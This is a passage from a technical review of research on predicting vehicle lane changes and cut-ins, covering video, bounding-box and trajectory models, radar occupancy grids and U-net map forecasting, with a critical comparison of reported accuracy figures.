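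*Lane Change Classification and Prediction with Action Recognition Networks* (Liang, Wang and Bhalerao, 2022) found that, as one would expect, accuracy fell as predictions were made earlier. It used equal numbers of clips from each class and gave the networks the whole camera picture, without marking any vehicle. The best accuracy was 84.8% for clips that included the crossing, 76.7% one second earlier and 65.0% two seconds earlier, where guessing would score 33%. Maps of what influenced one network's output highlighted the few frames in which the car reached the lane line, so that network was mostly recognising a manoeuvre in progress. The largest network did worst on the clips that included the crossing, probably because the dataset was too small for it.

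When Liang and colleagues drew boxes around the vehicles, with the target's box in its own colour channel, accuracy rose to 99.3% at the crossing and was still 98.9% two seconds before it. These figures are probably inflated. The paper describes the target as the vehicle that changes lane, so marking it may have revealed part of the answer. The researchers also appear to have made altered copies of the clips before dividing them into training and validation sets, so near-duplicates could have ended up in both.

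### A box and a few numbers

A much lighter method keeps only the vehicle's bounding box. A detector finds the vehicle in each frame, a tracker links the detections, and an LSTM reads a few numbers per frame, such as the box's position and size. Four numbers replace the 37,632 values in a small colour crop. This makes only the classifier lighter, because the system must still run the detector on every frame.

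Nalcakan and colleagues used such a model to distinguish cut-ins from lane passes, in which the other car goes by without cutting in, and reached an accuracy of 0.9585. This distinction is more relevant to cruise control than whether a car will change lanes left, right or not at all, because many lane changes don't affect the ego vehicle. It is also easier to guess correctly, because there are two possible answers instead of three.

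*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes two other attempts at this on the PREVENTION dataset. Laimona and colleagues used only the coordinates of the box's centre, while Amer and Elias added the vehicle's distance and the direction it was pointing.

A car's bounding box alone gives no information about lane markings, turn signals or neighbouring cars. If the box moves left in the picture, the car may be changing lane, the road may be bending, or the ego vehicle may be steering right. Biparva and colleagues warn that pixel positions depend heavily on how the camera is mounted and set up, so a model trained on one car may need retraining for another.

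### Positions and speeds

Trajectory-based models take measured distances and speeds as input, so they can use the distance to the lane line, the closing speed on the vehicle ahead and the gaps in the next lane without learning to estimate them from pixels. However, they have no access to information missing from the measurements, which usually includes turn signals.

In *Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems*, Mozaffari, Arnold and colleagues (2021) redrew such measurements as pictures. Each picture shows 200 metres of road from above, centred on the target vehicle. A pixel covers one metre along the road but only 25 centimetres across it, which makes small sideways movements easier to detect. A small CNN takes a stack of pictures covering two seconds, divides the scene into quarters (front left, front right, rear left and rear right) and learns how much weight to give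 each.

The network produces two outputs. One is the probability of a left change, a right change or neither within the next 5.2 seconds. The other is the time left until the vehicle's centre crosses the line, which a planner needs in order to decide how gently it can brake. Training minimises both errors together:

L = L_class + γ · L_time

L_class penalises a low probability for the correct class, and L_time is the squared error of the predicted time. Training begins with examples just before the crossing and with γ = 0, so the network first learns to recognise obvious lane changes. Over the next five rounds, it gets examples from longer before the crossing, while γ rises to 1.

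The network classified 83% of highD examples correctly, with about a third of the examples in each class. Recall was close to 100% in the last 1.5 seconds before the crossing and fell to 60% at 5.2 seconds. The root-mean-square error in the predicted crossing time was 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.84 for an LSTM trained on the same data. More than about three seconds ahead, the network's predicted times tended to be too early, by a median of over half a second. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that most vehicles show no sideways movement that early, so the network has no basis for estimating when they will cross.

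In one example, a lorry is about to finish overtaking a slower one. At 5.2 seconds before the crossing, the network gives a 48% probability of a right change and 50% of no change. At 3.2 seconds, the probability of a right change is 85% and the predicted time to the crossing is 3.05 seconds. The forecast is useful to a planner even while the class is uncertain, because a car can start to leave more room when the probability is 48%, without braking hard.

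For these results, Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a drone or a camera on a building tracks every vehicle and sends the tracks to the ego vehicle. They expect the ego vehicle's own sensors to cover less of the scene and measure it less accurately.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, De Cristofaro and colleagues compared an LSTM, a CNN and a Transformer on the same highD data. The input at each moment was 36 numbers: the position and speed of the target vehicle, along and across the road, and the corresponding values for up to eight neighbours. An LSTM works through the moments in order. A Transformer compares every moment with every other, using an operation called attention:

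attention = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the input sequence, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The softmax turns the comparisons into weights, so a slight drift two seconds ago can contribute directly to the current prediction.

The best Transformer design scored 96.7% when the lane change could come within the next three seconds, and between 82.8% and 85.2% when it could come within the next six. Half the examples showed lane keeping. The best CNN was usually a point or two behind but sometimes ahead, and it had the highest single score, 97.5%, so the choice of architecture made less difference than the horizon. Whichever horizon it was trained on, the Transformer began to miss lane changes when the crossing was more than two to three seconds away. An average lane change in the Spanish recordings starts at about that point, which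 suggests that visible movement still provides most of the reliable evidence.

The Transformer also produced more false alarms at longer horizons. With two seconds of observation, it wrongly predicted a lane change for 2.7% of lane-keeping examples at a three-second horizon and 14.8% at six seconds. It hardly ever confused left and right lane changes, unlike the multiplier network on video.

The physics-informed model of December 2025, in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, adds calculated quantities to what an LSTM learns. A gap of 30 metres in the next lane is an opportunity if it is growing, but not if it is about to close. The model therefore fits a slope to each quantity over the recent past and estimates how long the gap will last. One of its inputs is:

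feasibility margin = expected lifetime of the gap − time needed to complete the lane change

A negative margin means the gap will probably close too soon. The model combines these quantities with the LSTM's output and passes them to LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees.

The work reports macro F1 as well as accuracy. F1 combines precision P and recall R for one class:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

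Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, so rare lane changes count as much as common lane keeping. On highD, the macro F1 was 0.951 with a horizon of one second before the start of the lane change and 0.887 with three seconds. On exiD, which contains drone recordings of motorway entries and exits, it was 0.939 and 0.853. The calculated quantities helped most around ramps. At three seconds, they raised the macro F1 of LightGBM alone from 0.782 to 0.821 on exiD, but only from 0.876 to 0.883 on highD. A Transformer given the raw tracks scored 0.652 on exiD. The test locations were separate from the training locations, so these results are stronger evidence than results from a random split of the same recordings.

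In June 2026, Manzour and colleagues at the University of Alcalá presented a lane-change model designed to explain its predictions. They turn 47 highD measurements into categories such as "close" or "much faster" and rule out impossible causal links, such as a future lane change affecting the present gap. A program then learns a graph of which variables influence which. The model can estimate how a prediction would change if one variable were different. In an illustrative calculation, setting the time to collision with the car ahead to "critical" raises the probability of a left change from 0.24 to 0.43. The program then looks for what made the time to collision critical, such as a high closing speed, and reports the whole causal chain.

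The average F1 was above 95% in the last three seconds before the line crossing, and the model could anticipate some manoeuvres seven to eight seconds ahead. Sideways movement influenced the predictions most, as expected so close to the crossing. The explanations describe what the model learned, and the paper states that they don't establish why a real driver changed lane.

The models so far treat one target vehicle at a time. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, from July 2026, predicts the intention and path of every relevant vehicle nearby. It represents the vehicles as nodes in a graph, with links that encode their relative positions and movements. Training penalises incompatible predictions, such as two cars moving into the same space. Intention accuracy was 90.1% on recordings of the American motorway I-80 and 91.0% on recordings of US-101. The predicted trajectories contained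 fewer collisions between vehicles than those of competing models. Like the physics-informed study, this one measures its prediction horizon from the start of the lane change, not from the line crossing.

Song's August 2026 work focuses on competitive cut-ins and uses game-theoretic inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers the reward that would explain drivers' recorded behaviour, and allows for each driver's best choice to depend on the other's. It could help predict how a cut-in driver will react if the ego vehicle closes the gap, which a label alone can't do. It is still weak at predicting cut-ins, as the most accurate version found only 24% of them.

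### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Ranking all these percentages would be misleading, as the table's fourth column shows. That column gives the approximate accuracy of a program that always answers "no lane change".

| Work | Recorded from | Horizon | Always "no lane change" | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biparva and colleagues | Car | 2 s before crossing | 81% | 91.9% accuracy |
| Liang and colleagues, unmarked video | Car | 2 s before crossing | 33% | 65.0% accuracy |
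| Mozaffari and colleagues | Drone | Within 5.2 s of crossing | 33% | 83% accuracy |
| De Cristofaro and colleagues | Drone | Within 3 s of crossing | 50% | 96.7% accuracy |
| Manzour and colleagues | Drone | Last 3 s before crossing | 33% | F1 above 95% |
| *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, highD | Drone | 3 s before start | 97–98% | 99.2% accuracy, macro F1 0.887 |

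The 97–98% in the last row is an estimate. Lane changes must make up 2–3% of the examples for an accuracy of 99.2% to be consistent with F1 scores of about 0.83 for the two kinds of lane change.

Two Transformers, both using highD with a three-second horizon, show how much the test conditions matter. De Cristofaro and colleagues' model reached 96.7% accuracy and a macro F1 of about 0.97, while the one in the physics-informed study reached 98.6% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.83. The second model's test had far more lane keeping, an earlier reference moment and unfamiliar locations, so we can't tell from these results which network is better.

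Models trained on highD start from nearly perfect tracks, which a camera in traffic can't supply, so a method that scores lower on PREVENTION could still be better. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of model on the same traffic and limit the trajectory model to what the car's own sensors measured.

Researchers also build most of these tests around known lane changes. They find each crossing in the recording, extract the seconds before it and add a chosen number of lane-keeping examples. A car on the road must instead judge every nearby vehicle repeatedly. In the balanced test of the six-second Transformer with two seconds of observation, about 85% of the lane-change predictions were correct. If only one vehicle in ten were about to change lane, the same error rates would give 84 correct predictions and 133 false ones per thousand vehicles, so only about 39% would be correct.

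Comparisons within one study are safer. Mozaffari and colleagues retrained five other models on their own examples, and their network was four percentage points more accurate than the best of them. Such comparisons can still favor the researchers' own model, which they usually know better than the ones they rebuild from other people's descriptions. For one of the five, Mozaffari and colleagues could reconstruct only 18 of the 21 input features.

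## How is radar data turned into a top-view map?

A car in traffic has to work out positions with its own sensors, because it doesn't have the near-perfect tracks of highD. Radar measures distance and radial speed well but is much less precise from side to side, the direction that matters most in a cut-in.

### From echoes to radar targets

Most automotive radars transmit chirps, which are short radio signals with a steadily rising frequency. By the time an echo comes back, the transmitter has reached a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the delay, and therefore the distance. A radar sends many chirps per scan. If an object is moving toward or away from the radar, its echo changes slightly from chirp to chirp, which gives its radial speed. Each echo reaches the antennas in a row at slightly different times, which gives the object's angle.

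The resolution of a measurement is the smallest difference at which two objects still appear as two. *CARRADA Dataset* (2020) has a formula for each:

distance: c / (2B)

radial speed: c / (2fT)

angle: c / (f · N · h · cos α)

Here c is the speed of light, B the band of frequencies a chirp covers, f the radar's frequency and T the duration of the scan. N is the number of receiving antennas, h the spacing between them and α the object's direction, measured from straight ahead. A chirp that covers 1 GHz can separate objects whose distances from the radar differ by 15 centimetres, and 22 milliseconds of chirps at 77 GHz can separate speeds 0.087 m/s apart. Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues used two radars with these resolutions for *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2021).

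Angular resolution is a car radar's weak point because the unit has room for only a limited number of antennas. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) lists a resolution of 1.5 degrees for the long-range mode of older radars and 1 degree for newer ones, compared with 0.1 degrees for a lidar. An angle of 1.5 degrees spans 2.6 metres at a distance of 100 metres and 3.9 metres at 150 metres. The latter is wider than a typical lane, so two cars side by side at that distance may appear as one unless their speeds differ.

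A radar scan produces a large block of numbers giving the strength of the echo at every combination of distance, angle and speed. The radar keeps only the values that stand out from their surroundings, typically less than 1% of the data according to *RadarOcc* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2024). This removes noise, but also weak echoes from real surfaces such as asphalt. Software then groups the remaining points and tracks them from scan to scan to produce a list of radar targets.

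### Sideways movement and ghosts

Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the right, drives exactly as fast as the ego vehicle and starts to move left at 1 m/s. That is roughly the average for the lane changes in PREVENTION. Only the part of this movement that points along the line of sight changes the radial speed:

1 m/s × 3.5 / 40.2 = 0.087 m/s

This is the smallest difference that the radars of Kraus and colleagues could resolve, and braking lightly would have the same effect. The measured angle also changes, but the same radars had an angular resolution of 1.8 degrees, or 1.3 metres at that distance, and the car needs more than a second to move that far. Tracking software can do better because it can estimate the direction of a lone object more finely than the resolution and average over several scans. However, averaging takes time, and the system's purpose is to warn early.

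Radar also reports objects that aren't there. Its waves are about 4 millimetres long, so many surfaces that scatter light act as mirrors for radar. Suppose a car is 40 metres straight ahead and a guard rail runs 5 metres to the left. A wave that bounces off the rail on its way to the car and comes straight back arrives from the car's true direction, but its longer path makes the car appear 40.6 metres away. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) describes this kind of ghost image. A wave that bounces off the rail both ways produces a mirror image beyond the rail, 10 metres to the left of the car, which moves left when the car moves right.

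Kraus and colleagues labelled about 100,000 ghost points and 600,000 points from real objects by hand. Ghosts are probably less common on motorways than this ratio of one to six, because the team deliberately provoked reflections by parking its car and having pedestrians and cyclists move past walls, parked cars and a guard rail. Moving objects caused most of the ghosts, since their echoes pass the radar's threshold more easily than echoes from stationary objects.

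Some indirect reflections are useful because a radar wave can bounce off the road, pass under a vehicle and reveal another vehicle hidden behind it. The detour adds so little distance that the hidden vehicle appears almost exactly where it is. This is an advantage over a camera for predicting cut-ins, because the hidden vehicle may be a slow lorry that is about to make a driver change lane.

### A drawing of vehicles or a grid of probabilities

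The term "top-view map" can mean two different things, the first of which is a drawing. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) describes the cut-in system on DRIVERTIVE, the University of Alcalá's research car. Its software draws a top-view map from radar targets that changes over time, and a network forecasts what the map will look like next.

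The group had published one way to make such a drawing two years earlier, although with vehicle positions from highD instead of radar. Izquierdo, Quintanar and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Crowded Highway Scenarios*, used a picture that covers 512 metres of road and is 32 metres wide. Each pixel stands for 1 metre along the road and 0.5 metres across it. A vehicle centred at (a, b) appears as a soft-edged blob:

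p(x, y) = exp(−(x − a)² / 2σ₁² − (y − b)² / 2σ₂²)

σ₁ is half the vehicle's length and σ₂ half its width. The value is 1 at the centre and 0.61 at the middle of the bumper, and it is practically zero in the next lane. Where two blobs overlap, the picture keeps the higher value. Fifteen pictures, one every 0.2 seconds, record 2.8 seconds of movement.

The blur depends on the vehicle's size, not on the sensor's uncertainty, so these values are not detection probabilities, although they resemble them. Drone footage supplies each vehicle's length and width, which a radar target often lacks. The map can be no more accurate than the target list it is drawn from, because it shows any false targets that the tracking software fails to remove as complete vehicles and omits any cars that the software has lost.

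The second kind of map is the occupancy grid, in which the software estimates the present state of each cell directly from the radar returns. The software doesn't decide what counts as a vehicle, so a guard rail or a mattress on the road appears the same way as a car. In this grid, a value of 0.6 means a 60% chance that the cell is occupied, provided that the sensor model is right.

### Updating one cell

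Each new scan changes the probability in a cell. Let p be the probability so far, q the probability that the new reading would suggest on its own, and p₀ the probability before any reading. Bayes' rule gives one expression for "occupied" and one for "free". Dividing the first by the second cancels everything that the two have in common and leaves a simple relation between odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p):

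new odds = old odds × odds from the reading / prior odds

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is faster to compute and avoids rounding problems near 0 and 1. With L = ln(p / (1 − p)):

new L = old L + ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If the prior is 0.5, the last term is zero. Two returns that each suggest 0.7, followed by a reading of 0.4, then have this effect:

| Reading | Added to L | L | Probability |
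|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | +0.847 | 0.847 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | +0.847 | 1.695 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | −0.405 | 1.289 | 0.78 |

To get back from L to a probability, the software computes 1 / (1 + exp(−L)).

The method treats every reading as independent evidence. A ghost that reappears in the same cell violates this assumption, and five readings of 0.7 raise the probability to 0.99. The Markov chain in the Alcalá group's image classifier has the same weakness.

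The other assumption is that nothing moves, as *A Random Finite Set Approach for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2016) points out. A car at 125 km/h covers 1.7 metres between two scans of a radar that works 20 times a second, so it is over any one cell for only two or three scans. Suppose the cell's occupancy probability is 0.84 when the car leaves. Readings of 0.4 then need five scans to bring the probability below 0.5. In that quarter of a second the car moves almost 9 metres, so the grid shows it with a long tail.

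### The inverse sensor model

The values 0.7 and 0.4 come from an inverse sensor model. A forward model would calculate what the radar should measure in a known scene, while an inverse model goes from the measurement back to the scene. *All-Weather sub-50-cm Radar-Inertial Positioning* (2020) sorts the cells into four types:

- cells close to a return, which are probably occupied
- cells between the radar and a return, which are probably free
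- cells in view with no return in their direction
- cells out of view or behind another object, about which the scan gives no information

A hand-made model uses formulas to assign values to these types. In *Radar-based Dynamic Occupancy Grid Mapping and Object Detection* (2020), the probability of occupation peaks at each radar return and falls off around it. The model gives stretches without returns a lower probability of being free the further away they are, because radar often misses small objects at long range.

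Such rules work well for lidar, whose dense beams would hit almost anything in the way. With radar, a stretch with no detections may still contain a car whose bodywork reflected the wave away from the sensor. A cautious designer therefore chooses occupancy probabilities close to 0.5, but then it takes many scans to establish whether a space is free or occupied, and there isn't time for that at motorway speed.

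A single probability is also ambiguous, because a value of 0.5 may mean either that the radar has never observed the cell or that the evidence is evenly split. Many radar grids therefore store three numbers per cell that add up to one: the evidence for "occupied", the evidence for "free", and the remainder, "unknown". If two readings each give 0.4 to "occupied" and 0.6 to "unknown", combining them gives 0.64 to "occupied" and 0.36 to "unknown".

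### Giving each cell a velocity

The dynamic grid in *Dynamic Occupancy Grids for Object Detection* (2024) gives each cell probabilities for four states: unknown, free, static and dynamic. Radial speed distinguishes static from dynamic. After the software subtracts the ego vehicle's own motion, a guard rail has a radial speed of about zero and a car ahead has nearly its full road speed. This method fails for a vehicle crossing the line of sight at a right angle, which is a problem at junctions but rarely on motorways.

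Dynamic grids usually represent velocity with particles, each of which is a guess with a position, a velocity and a weight. In *Dual-Weight Particle Filter for Radar-Based Dynamic Bayesian Grid Maps* (2023), the weights in a cell add up to the probability that a moving object occupies it, and the spread of the particles' velocities represents the uncertainty in velocity. At every scan, the software moves each particle according to its velocity. It then raises the weight of particles that land where the radar has a return and lowers the weight of the others. New particles can take their initial speed from the Doppler measurement.

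This lets the grid measure sideways movement indirectly. Suppose half of the particles for a car 40 metres ahead go straight on, and the other half also move left at 1 m/s. After 0.2 seconds the two groups are 20 centimetres apart, which is one cell in a fine grid. With exact measurements, the wrong group would already start to lose weight. But an angular resolution of 1.8 degrees spans six cells at that distance, so it may take about a second before the radar returns clearly fit one group better.

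### Learning the sensor model from lidar

A network can learn the inverse sensor model from examples instead. During data collection, the car carries both a radar and a lidar, and the lidar provides the correct map. After training, the network needs only the radar. *Probably Unknown* (2018) did this with a rotating radar that scanned all around the vehicle but did not measure Doppler speeds.

*Deep RADAR Inverse Sensor Models for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (Wei, Yan and Schreier, 2023) applies the idea to ordinary car radars on fast roads. The researchers drove about 210 kilometres with six radars and a roof lidar, and kept 30 kilometres at separate locations for testing. The network receives one scan from one radar as a grid of distances and angles, with a 1 wherever there is a return. It classifies every cell as free, occupied or unknown. To make the labels, the researchers combined several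 lidar scans and filled in the full outline of moving vehicles, because lidar usually captures only two sides of a vehicle.

| True state | Model's answer | Hand-made model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | 60.3% | 85.7% |
| Free | Occupied | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Free | Unknown | 36.1% | 11.1% |
| Occupied | Occupied | 15.3% | 38.7% |
| Occupied | Free | 48.6% | 19.9% |
| Occupied | Unknown | 36.1% | 41.4% |

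The most dangerous mistake is to classify an occupied cell as free. The hand-made model did this for almost half of the occupied cells and the learned model for a fifth. The learned model still correctly classified only 39% of occupied cells. The share of vehicles it detected may differ, because many of the cells belong to guard rails and a few correct cells may be enough to reveal a car.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the network two scans at once. Its occupied cells then matched those from the lidar slightly better, but it sometimes treated a moving car as noise, or accumulated noise as an object. They went back to single scans and let the dynamic grid combine them over time. Doppler speeds were valuable at that stage because without them parts of the guard rail appeared to move.

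They conclude that the network works with radars in other positions on the car, but their figures support this only partly. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells occupied in both the prediction and the labels, divided by the number occupied in at least one. On a second car, the IoU for occupied cells rose by about two percentage points for the rear and front left radars. It fell from 31% to 24% for the central front radar, the one that faces a car cutting in.

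### 4D radar

Newer radars also measure elevation, the angle above or below the horizontal. Manufacturers call them 4D radars because they measure distance, two angles and radial speed. Measuring elevation lets the grid have stacked layers of cells, called voxels, which helps distinguish a stationary car from a bridge over the road.

Ding and colleagues built RadarOcc, a network that uses all the radar data, up to 500 megabytes per scan, instead of only the few points above the threshold. For vehicles, people and other foreground objects within 51 metres, a standard network reached an IoU of 1.9% with radar points and 7.2% with the fuller data. RadarOcc reached 15.8%, and a network using a 64-beam lidar reached 29.9%. Thresholding discards much of the evidence for vehicles, but radar still performs much worse than lidar in clear weather, even with the full data.

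Sebastian, Berthold and colleagues (2026), in *On Learning Spatial Structure from Pre-Beamforming Per-Antenna Range-Doppler Radar Measurements*, skipped the angle calculation and trained a network directly on the signals from the separate antennas. It reached an IoU of 0.24, compared with 0.06 for a method that uses distance alone. They had no calibration data for a conventional angle calculation, so the result shows that the approach works but not that it is better than the conventional one.

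Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used only radar points as input in *4D-ROLLS*, which makes their network fast enough to produce about 30 maps a second. They made the training labels from lidar by marking a spot just in front of each lidar return as free and one just behind it as occupied. On one of their two datasets, the average distance between the network's surfaces and the real ones was 16% to 51% greater than for a comparable lidar method.

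Liu and colleagues warn that radar sometimes detects an object behind another one that is missing from the lidar label. Training on that label teaches the network to delete a correct detection. This matters for cut-ins because the network could then miss a hidden lorry, which radar is unusually good at finding.

*RadarGSOcc* (Goenawan, Paek and Kong, October 2026) presented a network that processes echo strength and Doppler speed in separate branches before combining them. Its overall IoU was 38.2%, compared with 36.4% for RadarOcc on the same data, and most of the gain came from road surface and vegetation. For cars, its IoU was only 0.6%, against RadarOcc's 6.3%. With cars, lorries and buses in one class, it was 2.6% against 6.5%. Lidar networks scored only 1.5% to 3.3% for cars on this test, so the test's labels may be part of the problem. Even so, a map that represents cars this poorly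 is a weak basis for predicting cut-ins. The map also updates only about three times a second and covers only 51 metres, whereas the time gaps of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds in Song's definition of a cut-in correspond to 33 to 150 metres at 120 km/h.

### Rain, fog and snow

Bad weather is the main argument for radar, but it is hard to test because the lidar that supplies the correct answers fails too. Liu and colleagues could only show example pictures from smoke. Goenawan and colleagues counted how much of the space each network marked as occupied:

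| Sensor | Normal | Sleet | Rain | Fog | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.5% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 18.9% |
| Lidar | 29.8% | 9.7% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| 4D radar | 26.5% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 15.3% |

In fog, the lidar network lost about two thirds of its occupied space and the radar network lost none, but in snow the radar network lost more than 40%. These percentages measure how much space a network marks as occupied, not whether it marks the right places. The camera network's steady figures therefore don't show that its maps are correct, since a network that marked the same cells in every picture would show no loss. The bad-weather recordings also come from different roads and times of day. The table is good evidence that lidar performs worse in fog and sleet, but weaker evidence that the radar maps remain correct.

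### A map of the present

Nearly all of these methods estimate where things are now. Ding and colleagues list the lack of forecasting among RadarOcc's limitations. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field up to August 2026 in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* and found that occupancy methods for 4D radar generally don't assign a velocity to each voxel, even when they combine several scans.

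A dynamic grid includes velocities, so it can move its particles ahead by a second or two, but this only extends the current movement. If a car is still driving straight towards a slow lorry, the extrapolation keeps it in its lane, even if a human driver could easily see the lane change coming. Anticipating the lane change requires a network that has learned from many recorded scenes how such maps tend to develop.

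## How does a network forecast where vehicles will be on the map?

Training examples for a network that forecasts top-view maps are easy to collect, because the correct forecast for any moment is the map that the sensors produced a few seconds later.

The network takes a stack of maps from the last few seconds and predicts a stack of maps for the next few seconds. Engineers call this image-to-image prediction. The network outputs a number for every pixel of every future map, whereas the lane-change classifiers output three probabilities for a whole picture.

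### The U-net

In their 2020 paper, Izquierdo and colleagues drew vehicles as soft-edged blobs and used a U-net to forecast their positions on the map. The U-net is a kind of CNN first developed to mark structures in biomedical images. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as the source of the forecaster on DRIVERTIVE.

An ordinary classifier shrinks a picture step by step to a few numbers, which are enough for a label but don't preserve exact positions. A U-net adds a second half that enlarges the picture again. On the shrinking path, each level halves the height and width and doubles the number of channels, which are the layers of features at each position. On the expanding path, each level does the reverse. With six levels, a map of 512 by 256 pixels shrinks to 8 by 4 and then grows back to full size.

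Skip connections join the two paths. Each one copies the features from a shrinking level to the expanding level of the same size, where the network combines them with the coarser features from the level below. The coarse features can represent a car closing on a slow lorry 50 metres ahead, and the copied ones preserve the car's position to within a pixel.

The network treats moments in time as channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a photograph, so it forecasts all vehicles at all future moments in a single pass. Forecasting thirty vehicles therefore takes no longer than forecasting three. The network also doesn't need a preset number of neighbouring vehicles, unlike the models that take a fixed list of up to eight.

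One vehicle can affect the forecast for another only if both lie within the network's receptive field, the part of the input that can influence a given output pixel. For a U-net with n levels, the field extends this many pixels in each direction:

r = 2 · (3 + 5 · (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1))

The reach is 76 pixels with four levels, 156 with five and 316 with six. A seventh level would have doubled it again but made the network too large for the graphics card's memory.

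### The Alcalá forecaster in full

The 2020 model was trained on highD, whose vehicle positions come from drone recordings. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction on Highways Using Bird Eye View Representations* (Izquierdo, Quintanar and colleagues, 2022) applied it to PREVENTION, which was recorded from a car in traffic.

The newer map covers 102.4 metres of road and 12.8 metres to either side. Each pixel stands for 20 centimetres along the road and 10 centimetres across it. At four maps per second, the network takes in eight maps, from 1.75 seconds ago to the present, and forecasts eight more, from 0.25 to 2 seconds ahead. A car that moves sideways at 1 m/s shifts by two or three pixels from one map to the next. In the 2020 version, which used half-metre pixels and five maps per second, the same car would shift by less than half a pixel.

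The software draws vehicles as the same soft-edged blobs as in 2020, with a value of 1 at the centre, but it now draws every vehicle at the size of a car, 5 metres by 1.8. Lorries therefore appear much shorter than they are. The future maps used for training include only vehicles that also appear in the latest past map, because the input contains no information about cars that are still out of range.

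Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the forecast value p̂ and the correct value p over all N pixels:

loss = √( (1/N) · Σ (p̂ − p)² )

The 2020 version used the same formula without the root.

The network's output is a set of pictures, so the software has to turn them back into positions:

1. It finds the brightest pixel in a forecast map. If the value is 0.5 or less, it stops.
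2. It takes a vehicle-sized rectangle around that pixel and averages the pixel positions inside it, weighting each by its value.
3. It records the average as a vehicle's position, sets the rectangle to zero and starts again.

The second step recovers much of the precision lost in drawing. In one test with pixels a metre wide, the brightest pixel was 37 centimetres from the vehicle's true position along the road, while the weighted average was 1.5 centimetres away. In 2020, when the maps still showed lorries at full length, the rectangle used in the third step was too short to erase a lorry completely, so the software counted what remained as a second vehicle.

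Finally, the software matches the extracted positions with the vehicles on the latest past map, choosing the pairs that lie closest together overall.

Izquierdo and colleagues also tried drawing vehicles as hard-edged rectangles, which raised the average error along the road after two seconds from 0.76 to 1.04 metres. The version that did best had no lane markings. Adding them made no real difference, perhaps because they were only one pixel wide.

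### Comparison with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter is the standard tool for following a moving object through noisy measurements, and it served as the baseline. It keeps an estimate of each vehicle's position (x, y) and speed (vₓ, v_y), together with the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step it first predicts:

x → x + vₓ · Δt

y → y + v_y · Δt

The speeds stay the same. When a measurement arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

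new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case, the gain K lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction, and small when the measurement is noisy. To forecast two seconds ahead, the filter repeats the prediction step without corrections, so the forecast vehicle moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The table gives the mean absolute error on PREVENTION in metres, first along the road and then across it. The second column gives the receptive field in metres of road.

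| Method | Reach | After 0.25 s | After 1 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | – | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 1.13 / 1.04 |
| U-net, 4 levels | 15 m | 0.35 / 0.18 | 0.57 / 0.46 | 1.43 / 0.85 |
| U-net, 5 levels | 31 m | 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.59 |
| U-net, 6 levels | 63 m | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.53 |

After two seconds, the six-level network's error was 33% lower than the filter's along the road and 49% lower across it. Over all eight forecasts, its error averaged 0.47 metres along the road and 0.38 metres across it. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that the deeper networks did better because they could take other vehicles into account. That may be so, but at least part of the gain has a simpler explanation. The map moves with the ego vehicle, so a car that is 30 km/h slower shifts by almost 17 metres on it in two seconds. The four-level network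 has a reach of 15 metres, so it can't connect that car's current position with its future one.

The size of the improvement also depends on how good the filter was. Its root-mean-square error along the road, which gives large errors extra weight, was 1.20 metres after a quarter of a second. That is five times its mean absolute error, so some of its forecasts must have been wrong by several metres. Even emergency braking changes a car's position by only about 25 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so no manoeuvre can explain errors that large. The likely causes are faulty tracks or mismatched vehicles, so some of the network's advantage probably comes from coping with bad data. A second baseline that assumed no vehicle moves sideways would have been informative, because most vehicles keep their lane.

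On highD, the researchers compared the network with seven published trajectory models. Its error along the road was 0.53 metres after one second, the highest of the eight, and 1.23 metres after three seconds, within the others' range of 0.90 to 1.46 metres. They attribute the high error at one second to using images as an intermediate step, which loses some accuracy however short the forecast.

These errors don't apply directly to the car on the test track, because its software drew the map from radar targets, whereas the vehicle positions in PREVENTION also come from lidar and cameras. The six-level network took about 60 milliseconds per forecast on a 2017 graphics card, not counting the time to draw the map.

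### Probabilities for coarse cells

*Probabilistic Vehicle Trajectory Prediction over Occupancy Grid Map via Recurrent Neural Network* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2017) treats forecasting as classification. It divides 180 metres of road into 756 cells, each 5 metres long and 0.875 metres wide, a quarter of a lane. An LSTM takes one vehicle's recent positions and speeds, and a softmax gives the probability that the vehicle will be in each cell or off the map. The LSTM also takes the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn, because when the ego vehicle turns by one degree, a car 60 metres ahead shifts sideways on the map by more than the width of a cell.

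Each vehicle has its own copy of the LSTM, and the system merges their outputs into one map:

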